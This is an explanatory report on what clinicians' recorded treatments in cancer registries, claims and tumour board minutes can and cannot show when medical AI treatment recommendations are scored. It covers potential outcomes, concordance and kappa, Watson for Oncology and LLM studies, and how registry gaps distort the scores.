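# Treatment records as ground truth: what the treatments clinicians gave can and cannot show when medical AI is evaluated

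## What does a treatment record show, and what would show that a treatment was optimal?

Some medical AI systems recommend a treatment for an individual patient, while others predict how the patient will fare so that a clinician can choose. To judge whether the advice is good, an evaluator needs something to compare it with, and the most readily available source is the record of what clinicians did for earlier patients. The evaluator runs the system on those patients and counts how often its advice matches the treatment they received.

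A treatment record documents one choice and, if someone followed up with the patient, what happened afterwards. It doesn't show what would have happened under a different choice. To explain how much that matters, this section first describes what the records are and who makes them, then defines "the best treatment" precisely enough to test.

### Where the records come from

A cancer registry is an ongoing record of cancer cases in a hospital or region. The United States has no single national registry, and many researchers there use SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a programme of regional registries that the National Cancer Institute runs. SEER's *Cancer Registry* describes the job of cancer registrars as continual, systematic collection of data on the occurrence and characteristics of cancers. Registrars do not usually see the patient. According to the American Cancer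 Society's *cancer surveillance programs and data tracking*, the data usually start with a doctor's entry in the patient's health record and then go to hospital or population-based registries.

The main treatment entry is the "first course", which SEER's *First Course Treatment* defines as everything in the treatment plan that the patient received before the disease progressed or came back. This includes watching and waiting, if that was the plan, but not a drug started after a relapse.

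Electronic health records contain the notes, laboratory results, vital signs and drug doses that hospitals and clinics record to care for patients. Insurance claims are the bills providers send to insurers, with standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. In *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) consider health records better suited to clinical decisions because they follow a patient's condition in detail, while claims cover care inside and outside hospital over long periods. Neither source was created for research. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for drug companies, cautions that claims may not accurately reflect a disease or its full management, and that a hospital's records can miss care the patient received elsewhere. Some research databases combine sources, such as the one described in the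 National Cancer Institute's *Brief Description of the SEER-Medicare Database*, which links registry entries to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves Americans over 65.

Tumour board minutes record treatment plans. A tumour board, which many hospitals call a multidisciplinary team, is a regular meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others discuss difficult cases. Its goal, according to the *tumor board review* entry in the National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms, is to decide as a group on the best treatment plan for a patient. To find out whether the patient went through with the plan, someone has to look in one of the other databases.

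### How a treatment becomes a label

A model learns from a column in a table rather than from the consultation itself, and several people's decisions affect what that column records. Chemotherapy in a cancer registry is a good example because the coding rules are public. The Kentucky Cancer Registry's manual page, *RX Summ--Chemo*, gives registrars ten codes, but the resulting research files have only two values. The National Cancer Institute's data dictionary for one of these files lists 1 for "yes" and 0 for "none/unknown".

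| Registrar's code | Meaning | Value in the research file |
|---|---|---|
| 01, 02, 03 | Patient received chemotherapy (agents not documented, one agent, several agents) | Yes |
| 00 | Not part of the planned first course | None/unknown |
| 82 | Not given because of age, other illness or similar risks | None/unknown |
| 85 | Patient died before it could start | None/unknown |
| 86 | Recommended but not given, no reason stated | None/unknown |
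| 87 | Recommended, but the patient or family refused | None/unknown |
| 88 | Recommended, unknown whether given | None/unknown |
| 99 | Unknown whether recommended or given | None/unknown |

SEER combines "no" and "unknown" into one category for chemotherapy because it cannot reliably tell them apart. That category therefore includes patients who were too ill for chemotherapy, patients who turned it down and patients whose paperwork went missing.

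The "yes" also depends on conventions. Under the Kentucky rules, if a doctor replaces a drug with one from a different chemical group, the new drug counts as part of the second course and is left out of the field. Trastuzumab, a common breast cancer drug, counts as chemotherapy for patients diagnosed before 1 January 2013 and as immunotherapy for those diagnosed from that date on.

Treatment labels in claims data come from lists of codes. For the National Cancer Institute's *CoRe Cancer Treatment Files*, experts listed the procedure and drug codes that indicate systemic therapy, radiation or surgery. Any claim that contains a listed code produces a treatment entry, even if the insurer refused to pay, though a flag marks those cases. A summary file reduces the entries to indicators, such as whether the patient had a given type of treatment in the first year after diagnosis. Health-record networks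 use a similar method. In PEDSnet's *Chemotherapy, Drug Exposure* variable, a patient is marked "yes" if they have at least one code from a chemotherapy list and a code for an in-person visit.

The result in each case is the *recorded treatment*, meaning the treatment a database lists for a patient. Evaluators use it as the label to score a model against. Some of these labels are wrong, but suppose for now that all are right.

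### The outcome nobody sees

A row in such a database might show that a frail patient received drug A and was alive after two years. Whether drug A was a good choice depends on how the same patient would have done on drug B, which the row does not show.

Statisticians write this with *potential outcomes*. For a treatment *a*, the potential outcome Y(*a*) is the outcome the patient would have if given *a*, whether or not that happens. With two drugs, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), and the drug the patient takes determines which one is observed. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, call the observed outcome factual and the other counterfactual. The fundamental problem of causal inference is that we can never observe both outcomes for the same patient.

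For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, each row is consistent with two possibilities. A patient who took A and lived might also have lived on B, in which case the choice of drug made no difference to her survival, or she might have died on B, in which case the choice saved her life. A patient who took A and died might have died on B too, or B might have saved her. More rows do not resolve this, because each new patient's outcome is also recorded under only one of the two drugs.

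A biopsy can check a model's diagnosis that a lump on a scan is malignant, but no test can show how a patient would have fared on a treatment she did not have. Even a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance, cannot show this for an individual. A trial can compare averages between groups of similar people, so a workable definition of "optimal" has to be about averages too.

### Optimal treatments, rules and their value

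X stands for what is known about a patient before the decision, such as age, stage, fitness and test results. E[Y(*a*) | X = *x*] is the average outcome if all patients with characteristics *x* were given treatment *a*. The *optimal treatment* for a patient with characteristics *x* is the available option with the best average outcome, given what the patient values.

An optimal treatment can turn out badly under this definition. If 80% of patients like this one survive on treatment A and 70% on treatment B, A is optimal for her even if she is one of the 20% who die. Which treatment is optimal also depends on what is known. If a new blood test identified a group of these patients who do better on B, B would become optimal for them, although nothing about their bodies had changed.

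Whether a treatment is optimal also depends on which options are available. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012), a statistical paper on sequences of treatment decisions, considers only options that are ethical and possible for a patient with a given history, and defines the optimal strategy relative to those options. A drug that a hospital cannot get is therefore not the optimal treatment there, even if it would work best.

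An AI system that recommends treatments does more than handle one patient. It contains a *treatment rule*, a mapping from patient characteristics to a treatment, which the machine learning literature calls a policy. "Give A to everyone under 70 and B to the rest" is a rule, and so is a neural network with thousands of inputs. The *value* of a rule is the average outcome if every patient were to receive what the rule recommends:

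V = E[Y(rule(X))]

The formula applies the rule to a patient's characteristics X to get a treatment, takes the patient's potential outcome under that treatment, and averages these outcomes over the population. This average is the rule's value. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (2015) defines an optimal rule as one whose value is at least as high as that of any other rule.

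In practice, few people try to show that a treatment was optimal. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that nobody can hope to estimate a treatment's true effect for every patient, and that a reasonable goal, where guidelines are unclear, is a rule with a higher value than current practice. Their framework also lets the system defer (make no recommendation) when it is too uncertain which treatment is better. But missing outcomes are also a problem for estimating a rule's value, because wherever the rule and the clinician disagreed, the formula needs the outcome of the rule's choice, which nobody observed.

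This still leaves Y to be chosen, and the choice can change which treatment is optimal. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) mentions two versions for survival: the average of the logarithm of survival time, and the probability of being alive at a fixed year. Suppose half the patients who have an operation die at one year and half live for ten, while everyone who takes a drug lives exactly three years. At two years, 100% of the drug patients and 50% of the surgical patients are alive, so the drug is optimal. At five years, the figures are 0% and 50%, so the operation is optimal. The operation is also slightly better on average log survival time. Many patients would disagree about which treatment is better, without any of them being mistaken.

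The outcome Y can be something other than survival, such as freedom from severe side effects, a quality-of-life score, or a weighted mixture of outcomes, provided that higher means better. The patient has the best claim to choose the weights.

### An invented clinic

The definitions are easier to understand with an invented example, where the truth is known. A clinic treats 1,000 patients with the same cancer, 500 of them fit and 500 frail. It has two drugs and measures survival at two years.

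| Patients | Number | Survival if all took A | Survival if all took B | Share to whom clinicians give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 500 | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Frail | 500 | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The optimal treatment is A for fit patients and B for frail ones. A rule that follows this has a value of 65%, the average of 80% and 50%, because the two groups are the same size. Giving everyone A has a value of 60%, as does giving everyone B.

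The clinicians give A to 400 fit patients, of whom 320 survive, and B to 100, of whom 70 survive. They give A to 100 frail patients, of whom 40 survive, and B to 400, of whom 200 survive. In total, 630 patients survive, or 63%. That is more than would survive if every patient took the same drug, but 20 fewer than would survive under the best rule.

A single row of the clinic's database shows none of this. The 40 frail patients who took A and lived look like successes, although we would expect 50 out of 100 frail patients to live on B. The 80 fit patients who took A and died received the optimal treatment.

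The figures in the first line of the table, 80% and 70%, would show that A is optimal for fit patients, but a real clinic does not have that table. It has to estimate the figures from patients who happened to take one drug or the other. One obstacle is *confounding by indication*, which occurs when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. Here clinicians steer fit patients towards A, and fit patients live longer on either drug, so a simple comparison of everyone on A with everyone on B mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of fitness. Real databases often do not record the reasons for choosing a treatment. SEER lists patient preferences, physicians' recommendations, other illnesses and distance from a treatment centre among the factors that its registries do not capture.

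The estimate also requires *overlap*: every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each of the treatments compared. The clinic meets this condition because one fit patient in five takes B. If clinicians gave A to every fit patient, nobody could work out the 70% from the records.

The optimal treatment also depends on what patients want. Suppose drug A has harsh side effects, and some fit patients would give up 15 percentage points of survival to avoid them. For those patients, A's 80% survival is worth only 65%, so B is optimal at 70%. Now suppose that the clinicians asked about preferences, and that the 100 fit patients on B are exactly the ones who feel this way. Then every fit patient received the optimal treatment. If the clinicians instead prescribed B out of habit, and those 100 patients care only about survival, then all 100 received the wrong treatment. The database would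 be identical in both cases.

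## How is medical AI scored against what clinicians did, and what does agreement measure?

Evaluators of a real system have no table of true survival rates like the one for the invented clinic, so they often calculate the percentage of the system's recommendations that match what clinicians chose. This percentage is the system's *concordance*, and whatever the evaluators compare the recommendations with is the *reference standard*.

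### From a patient's file to a match

Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*. They took 101 consecutive patients with tumours of the central nervous system whose cases an Italian hospital's tumour board had reviewed. They condensed each file into a few lines on age, sex, general fitness, tumour type, earlier treatment and scan findings. They entered each summary into a new ChatGPT-4 session and asked whether it would give radiotherapy and, if so, to what area and at what dose. They then reduced both ChatGPT-4's answer and the board's decision to a yes or a no and counted the matches. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board in 76% of cases. Every patient received what the board decided, so the board's decision is also the recorded treatment here.

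Some information is lost when AI recommendations are compared with clinicians' decisions. Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment*, gave ChatGPT-4 the medical details of 91 women in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but not their preferences or social circumstances. If the board decided against chemotherapy because a woman didn't want it, ChatGPT-4 could match that decision only by luck. Scoring agreement as yes or no also loses information. In the Italian study, ChatGPT-4 and a human expert both recommended radiotherapy for 45 patients, which the yes-or-no count treats as 45 agreements, but they aimed it at the same area in only two-thirds of those patients.

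With more than two options, researchers need rules for sorting plans into categories. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, used five: surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation. It classified a combined plan by its first treatment. If the board recommended immediate surgery and the model recommended chemotherapy followed by surgery, that counted as a disagreement, although both plans included surgery. If one recommended chemotherapy alone and the other recommended chemotherapy to prepare for surgery, that counted as a match.

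### Percentages, kappa and top-k

Percentage agreement is the number of matching cases divided by the number of cases. Its weakness is that two parties who both favour a common answer will often agree even if neither pays any attention to the patient. *Cohen's kappa* tries to correct for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each party gave each answer as often as it did, but to patients chosen at random. In the invented clinic, the clinicians and the best rule each give drug A to half the patients, so they would agree half the time by chance. They agree on 80% of patients, which gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

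Kappa and percentage agreement can rank the same comparisons differently. ChatGPT-4 agreed with an independent specialist in 79% of the Italian cases and with the board in 76%, but its kappa was lower with the specialist (0.58) than with the board (0.61).

Umihanic and colleagues used a rating scale instead of categories. Four oncologists, two of them board members, compared ChatGPT-4's plans with the board's and rated them from 1 to 4, with an average of 3.31. Agreement among the oncologists, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.31, so they often gave the same plan different ratings.

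Some models rank options instead of naming one. For these, evaluators use *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the recorded treatment is among the model's k highest-ranked options. *PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model for intensive care, which forecasts a patient's condition in six-hour steps. For each decision, the model received a list of possible actions, each of them either no new treatment or something from the patient's earlier record. It predicted what would follow each action, and a fixed formula turned those predictions into a score. The action with the least predicted trouble ranked first.

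The clinicians' recorded action ranked first in 74.8% of cases and in the top two in 91.3%. These figures cover only the decisions for which the recorded action was on the list, about 56% of those that involved a treatment. If the rest counted as misses, the scores would be about 42% and 51%. High top-2 accuracy is also easy to achieve when lists are short. ACWM, one of the models Kan and colleagues used for comparison, ranked the recorded action first in only 36% of cases but in the top two in 78%.

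### Watson for Oncology

The largest group of concordance studies concerns Watson for Oncology, a system IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of decision-support systems, 26 of which tested Watson. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained Watson. They scored its answers to more than 550 breast cancer test cases, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019).

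Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It gave no answer for some patients. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, these included people with certain lung cancer mutations whose disease had progressed during treatment. A study that excludes such patients tests Watson only on the cases it was built for.

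Researchers usually counted a match if the clinicians' choice was in either Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" group. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) used this rule when pooling nine studies. Among 310 Chinese lung cancer patients in Wu and colleagues' review, the clinicians' choice was in the "recommended" group in 35% of cases. Adding the "for consideration" group raised concordance to 85%.

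Agreement varied widely, even within one hospital. At a Chinese university hospital, Watson agreed with the clinicians on 23 of 24 ovarian cancer patients (96%) but only 5 of 42 stomach cancer patients (12%). They disagreed there because Watson's choice was too expensive, unavailable, too aggressive or inconvenient for the patient, or because the doctors preferred a local alternative (Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*). McNamara and colleagues note that differences in Thailand often came from regional guidelines.

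A low agreement score may reveal little about the quality of an AI's advice, as one study in Wu and colleagues' review shows. Zhao and colleagues found that Watson matched a Chinese tumour board for 77% of breast cancer patients who needed treatment after surgery, but for only 27.5% of those with metastatic disease. About 40% of the metastatic disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. In another 43%, Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the board wanted a combination. Umihanic and colleagues, discussing the same study, add that the American guidelines cite no evidence that combinations work better, so Watson's recommendation may have been better supported than the board's.

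In the other case, from Korea, Lee and colleagues found that concordance in metastatic bowel cancer was 64.2% before the country's insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. Doctors then switched to the new drugs while Watson kept recommending the older regimens, and concordance fell to 20.3%. Advice that had counted as a match could therefore become a mismatch without changing.

Agreement also depends on the reference standard. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues, 2026) includes a study by Arriaga and colleagues of 4,703 breast cancer patients in China, India and Thailand, in which Watson agreed with tumour boards in 88.2% of cases and with individual clinicians in 61.5%. Differences between countries may explain part of that gap. Watson may also have reflected the habits of Memorial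 Sloan Kettering, the hospital that trained it. Of the three breast cancer specialists in McNamara and colleagues' study, the one who had worked there chose Watson's "recommended" option 84% of the time, against 75% for the others, though a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Many of these studies had commercial ties, and Salazar-Garcés and colleagues rate several as at high risk of bias from funding or conflicts of interest. But one of the clearest warnings about concordance comes from a paper with IBM co-authors, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). It says that the method lacks a good gold standard and that decisions in practice "are not always optimal", which is part of the reason for building such a system.

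Researchers at a hospital in Bangkok compared 313 pairs of treatments, each made up of Watson's choice and the one the patient received. The two were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of oncologists, who did not know which treatment was Watson's, judged the other 147 pairs and found Watson's choice unacceptable in 75 and the clinicians' choice unacceptable in 47. The identical choices passed as correct without review, even though the panel rejected nearly a third of the clinicians' choices that it did review.

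### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Since about 2023, researchers have repeated these studies with general-purpose language models. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reports 62% to 76% concordance with conventional tumour boards across several cancers. This range is hard to interpret because the studies count matches differently. In one of them, Birsin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with a board on 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The two agreed in 70.4% of cases when there were three options (observation, a single type of chemotherapy or a stronger combination), and in 91.1% when the only question was whether to treat. The agreement rate similarly depends on whether partial matches count as well as exact ones. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* gives exact and partial match rates for Lung Cancer Assistant, an earlier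 British system that its developers compared with recorded treatments.

| System and cases | Stricter count | Looser count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 310 lung cancer patients | "Recommended" only: 35% | Plus "for consideration": 85% | Wu and colleagues |
| Watson, 313 pairs of treatments | Identical: 53% | Identical, or both choices acceptable to the panel: 70% | Suwanvecho and colleagues |
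| Lung Cancer Assistant, guideline rules | Exact match: 57% | Including partial matches: 79% | *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* |
| ChatGPT-5, 179 colon cancer patients | Three options: 70% | Treat or observe: 91% | Liu and colleagues |

The Italian radiotherapy study is unusually helpful because it compares ChatGPT-4 with an independent human specialist. The specialist read the same summaries as ChatGPT-4, without knowing what the board had decided, and agreed with the board in 90% of cases (kappa 0.72), compared with 76% for ChatGPT-4. Even a competent doctor, then, disagreed with the board in one case out of ten, and few people would call all of those disagreements mistakes, so a model has no obvious reason to aim for 100% agreement.

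Tini and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4 tended to recommend too much radiotherapy when judged against the board's decisions, but too little when judged against European guidelines. It disagreed with the board on 24 patients, and in 18 of them it recommended radiotherapy where the board did not. In the 61 most straightforward cases, it disagreed with the guidelines on 14, each time omitting radiotherapy that they recommended. The board itself often withheld radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended.

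Jo and colleagues' study shows why the mix of decisions matters. They gave 107 consecutive cases to four models through the ordinary chat interfaces, four times each. On the first try, GPT-4o matched the board in 78 cases (72.9%), GPT-5.2 in 73 (68.2%), Gemini 3 Pro in 72 (67.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 52 (48.6%). Jo and colleagues call this moderate alignment.

The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. Each case had one correct category, with combined plans counted under whichever treatment came first, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would match the board in 77 cases, or 72.0%. That is one fewer than GPT-4o matched and more than any of the other three models did. Jo and colleagues also report F1-scores, which for chemotherapy combine the share of the board's chemotherapy patients that a model found with the share of its chemotherapy answers that matched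 the board's choice. The best model scored 0.836 for chemotherapy, while the program that always gave that answer would score 0.837.

Unlike the program, GPT-4o identified some of the patients whom the board sent to surgery, so its kappa was 0.43, while the program's would be zero. But GPT-4o also missed some of the chemotherapy patients. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which neither percentage agreement nor kappa takes into account.

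The ranking was also unstable. GPT-4o's later answers differed from its first about 30% of the time. Jo and colleagues also scored each model on its most frequent answer instead of its first, leaving out cases where no answer was most frequent. Gemini 3 Pro then came top with 74.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 48.6% to 66.3%.

HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers, has done better in a larger and more varied set of cases. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps. This one turns a patient's documents into a structured summary, then chooses whether to use guideline flowcharts, interpret genetic variants, or look up similar patients among more than 2,000 past tumour board discussions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), it agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555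 cases at a second academic centre. Agreement was then 82.8% in a month-long silent trial, which ran alongside normal care without influencing it and included 64 consecutive patients.

The 555 cases covered 47 diseases, so a single stock answer would probably do much worse here than in Jo and colleagues' study. HemaGuide's concordance is therefore good evidence that it can reproduce what boards decide, including at another hospital. But HemaGuide works partly by looking up what boards did for similar patients, so it can repeat a bad habit that boards share, and doing so will raise its concordance. Its developers say they have not yet shown that it improves patient outcomes.

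### How agreement can rank rules backwards

We can compare agreement with survival directly in the invented clinic. The patients, drugs and survival rates stay the same, so A is still better for fit patients and B for frail ones, but the clinicians now give A to 80% of each group.

| Rule | Agreement with clinicians | Kappa | Survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for fit, B for frail (best rule) | 50% | 0 | 650 |
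| A for everyone | 80% | 0 | 600 |
| B for everyone | 20% | 0 | 600 |
| B for fit, A for frail (worst rule) | 50% | 0 | 550 |
| Exact copy of each clinician's choice | 100% | 1 | 600 |

The best rule agrees with the clinicians on 80% of fit patients but only 20% of frail ones, which averages 50%. Giving everyone A scores 80%, but 50 more patients die than under the best rule. The worst rule also scores 50%, although 100 more patients die under it than under the best. Kappa doesn't help, because it is zero for every rule except an exact copy of the clinicians' choices, and that copy saves no more patients than giving everyone the same drug.

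Agreement can rank treatment rules correctly. In the original version of the clinic, clinicians gave A to 80% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones, so the best rule scores 80% and giving everyone A scores 50%. The two versions differ in how good the clinicians' choices were, and researchers who run a concordance study assume those choices were good.

### When agreement is worth measuring

When there are only two treatment options, the possible range of a model's accuracy can be calculated from how often it agrees with clinicians and how often they choose the better treatment. Suppose that clinicians choose the better treatment for 98% of patients and the model agrees with them on 76%. The model must then be right for between 74% and 78% of patients, so concordance is almost as good as a direct measure of accuracy. Now suppose that clinicians are right for 80% of patients and the model agrees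 with them on 80%. The model could be right for as few as 60%, if all its disagreements concern patients the clinicians got right, or for 100%, if they all concern patients the clinicians got wrong.

Concordance is therefore most useful where clinicians are almost always right, which tends to be where the decision is easy. There it can catch gross errors, such as a model often recommending surgery for patients whose tumours surgeons cannot remove. Jo and colleagues found 17 patients for whom all four models disagreed with the board on the first try, but none was among the 31 with such tumours. These disagreements were more common when board members were less sure, although only seven patients fell into the least certain group. When the board is unsure, a mismatch is much weaker evidence of which side was wrong.

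Agreement can also show whether a system fits local practice. The fall in Korea from 64.2% to 20.3% showed that Watson's recommendations had not kept up with what Korean doctors could now prescribe. A hospital considering buying the system would want to know this, even though the fall is not direct evidence about survival.

Concordance is the right measure when software is meant only to imitate clinicians. For example, a hospital might want software that drafts the plan its tumour board will probably agree on, so that the meeting can spend more time on difficult cases. A draft that matches the board's plan is then a success by definition. The concordance score should preferably appear next to the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.

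Several research teams acknowledge that they would need evidence beyond agreement to claim that a model does more than imitate clinicians. Liu and colleagues call concordance a benchmarking tool for comparing models and finding where they diverge from clinicians, and stress that it does not imply validity. Jo and colleagues write that a board's decision is not necessarily the single correct answer. Kan and colleagues, the most explicit, treat agreement with recorded actions as "a clinician-behavior surrogate, not as evidence of treatment optimality", because the records lack outcomes for the treatments that patients didn't receive.

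## Why might a recorded treatment be missing, mistaken or not the best choice?

The scores in the previous section all depend on an accurate record of what clinicians did. But cancer registries miss a lot of treatment, and a model that recommends the chemotherapy a patient had is marked wrong if the registry has no entry for it. An accurate entry can also document a poor choice, which is harder to detect.

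### How much treatment do registries miss?

Noone, Lund and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of SEER Treatment Data With Medicare Claims*, compared SEER and Medicare insurance records for 433,415 people aged 65 or older who were diagnosed with cancer of the bladder, breast, bowel, lung, ovary, pancreas or prostate between 2000 and 2006. They took the Medicare bills from the year after diagnosis as the truth. SEER had a record of chemotherapy for 68% of the patients with a bill for it, and of radiotherapy for 80% of the patients with a bill for that.

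These percentages are the *sensitivity* of SEER's data. *Specificity* is the share of people without a bill for a treatment who also have no entry for it in SEER. For chemotherapy, it was about 98%. An entry for chemotherapy in SEER is therefore fairly reliable, and 90% of the patients with one also had a bill. A missing entry is less informative, because SEER had no entry for 32,184 people whose doctors had billed for chemotherapy.

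SEER's data included 74% of chemotherapy for patients aged 65 to 69 but only 47% for those aged 85 and over, and the figure ranged from 60% to 79% across registries. Most of the registries' information comes from hospitals, but many patients have chemotherapy in a doctor's office or take it as tablets at home. Part of the gap arises because a year of bills can include second-course drugs, which SEER deliberately leaves out. But sensitivity rose only to 72% when Noone and colleagues counted just the first four months of bills.

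The patients in that check fell ill two decades ago, yet SEER still quotes the 68% and 80% figures in its terms of use for data that run to 2023. Newer checks are narrower. Healy, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *The accuracy of chemotherapy ascertainment among colorectal cancer patients*, surveyed people in Detroit and Georgia who had surgery between 2011 and 2013 for stage III bowel cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The registries had recorded chemotherapy for 90% of the 1,068 patients who reported having it. This is better than the 71% that Noone and colleagues found for bowel cancer, but registries elsewhere may not do as well, because many hospitals in both areas belong to an accreditation scheme that tracks this treatment, and Georgia had helped to pilot a rapid reporting system for it.

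Even here, a "no" was unreliable. The registries listed 256 of the surveyed patients as having had no chemotherapy, but 104 of them (41%) said they had had it. When most patients receive a treatment, even a low rate of missed entries can make treated patients a large share of those recorded as untreated. Conversely, 33 patients who reported no chemotherapy had an entry for it. Many of them had a prescription for capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, and may not have thought of it as chemotherapy.

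*Evaluation of the Completeness of Managed Care Data to Identify Cancer Diagnoses* (2023) covers patients diagnosed with breast, bowel, prostate or lung cancer between 2015 and 2017. The kappa for agreement between SEER and Medicare data was 0.61 to 0.82 for chemotherapy, depending on the cancer, and above 0.75 for radiotherapy. The two sources still disagreed about some patients, and kappa cannot be used to tell which source was wrong.

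Registries in other countries can be more reliable. *Validation of primary and outcome data quality* found that a Swedish breast cancer registry had a sensitivity of 89% for chemotherapy and 95% for radiotherapy. *Real-time data in cancer registries* reports on software in the Netherlands that extracts data directly from hospital records. The software misclassified 3% of combination therapies but identified all other treatments correctly. An evaluator therefore needs the error rates for the specific database, cancer and treatment.

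### What missing entries do to a score

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients had chemotherapy, that the registry's sensitivity is 68% and that its specificity is 95%. A model that is always right about who was treated would get this score:

score = (share treated × sensitivity) + (share untreated × specificity) = (0.5 × 0.68) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 81.5%

The model matches the registry on 340 of the 500 treated patients and 475 of the 500 untreated ones. All 185 of its apparent errors are errors in the registry. The 95% agreement for untreated patients is an assumption, close to the Swedish figure. With the 98% from the Medicare comparison, the model's score would be 83%.

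An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate what share of patients really had chemotherapy. The registry records 36.5% as treated, so the true share is (0.365 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05) = 50%. But this calculation does not identify the 160 treated patients among the 635 with a "no", and a model's score depends on which patients they are.

Missing entries can lower one model's score more than another's, so the better model might not come top, as Noone and colleagues' counts show. The table takes Medicare bills as the truth and scores two imaginary programs against SEER. One always correctly identifies who had chemotherapy, and the other answers "no" for everybody. The table omits prostate cancer because Medicare bills do not reliably separate chemotherapy from hormone injections.

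| Cancer | Share of chemotherapy patients with an entry in SEER | Score of the program that is always right | Score of the program that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovary | 84% | 88% | 46% |
| Lung | 80% | 89% | 66% |
| Pancreas | 77% | 89% | 69% |
| Bowel | 71% | 90% | 78% |
| Breast | 69% | 92% | 85% |
| Bladder | 22% | 68% | 90% |

For bladder cancer, the program that always answers "no" scores 22 percentage points higher than the one that is always right, although it is wrong for 40% of patients. A real model could gain in the same way. If very old patients often have no chemotherapy entry in the registry it learns from, it will tend to predict "no" for them, and those predictions will count as correct when checked against the same registry.

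Missing entries can also make care look unequal. *Treatment Disparities in Radiation and Hormone Therapy Among Women Covered by Medicaid* (Bradley, Sabik and colleagues, 2023) studied women in Colorado who had surgery for breast cancers that hormone therapy can treat. In the state's cancer registry, 57% of the women on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, had an entry for hormone therapy, compared with 69% of those with private insurance. In the insurance claims, the figures were 93% and 92%. In the registry, women in rural areas also seemed less likely to receive hormone therapy, by 11 percentage points, but the claims showed no real difference.

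If a model recommended hormone therapy to exactly the women who had a claim for it and was scored against the Colorado registry, it would be marked right for 70% of the privately insured women and 60% of those on Medicaid. An evaluator could easily conclude that the model works less well for poorer women, when the difference comes from the record-keeping.

SEER's terms warn users that its chemotherapy and radiotherapy data cannot support estimates of how often doctors follow guidelines, or comparisons of outcomes by treatment received. The terms do allow the data to be used in studies that need only a group of patients who were definitely treated. *Compliance With Recommendations of the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER)* (Hong, Mariotto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 published studies that used the treatment data and found that 106 did not follow the recommendations and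 only three followed them fully.

### Drugs, doses and unfinished courses

A record can correctly show that a patient had chemotherapy without showing which drugs they had or why. *Machine learning nomograms for gastric cancer* (Naseri, Antikchi and Neamatzadeh, 2026) criticises a survival model for stomach cancer because it learned from SEER, where chemotherapy is a yes-or-no field. A fit patient who has three drugs before and after surgery, in the hope of a cure, gets the same "yes" as a patient with incurable disease who takes one drug to slow it. In a trial of the three-drug treatment, 36% of patients were alive after five years, whereas patients with incurable disease typically live for 8 to 12 months. If a system recommended the wrong one of these treatments, its recommendation would still match the record.

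SEER's treatment data cover only the first course, and the National Cancer Institute's *Virtual SEER Medicare Training* lists recurrences among the things that SEER does not collect or does not routinely release. SEER therefore has no recorded treatment to compare with a model's recommendation after a relapse. Data on tablets are also weak, because registrars struggle to find prescriptions. The programme is trying to fill that gap. Notes of a February 2026 meeting at SEER (2026) describe links to two pharmacy chains, CVS and Walgreens, which send data on patients who have recently collected drugs.

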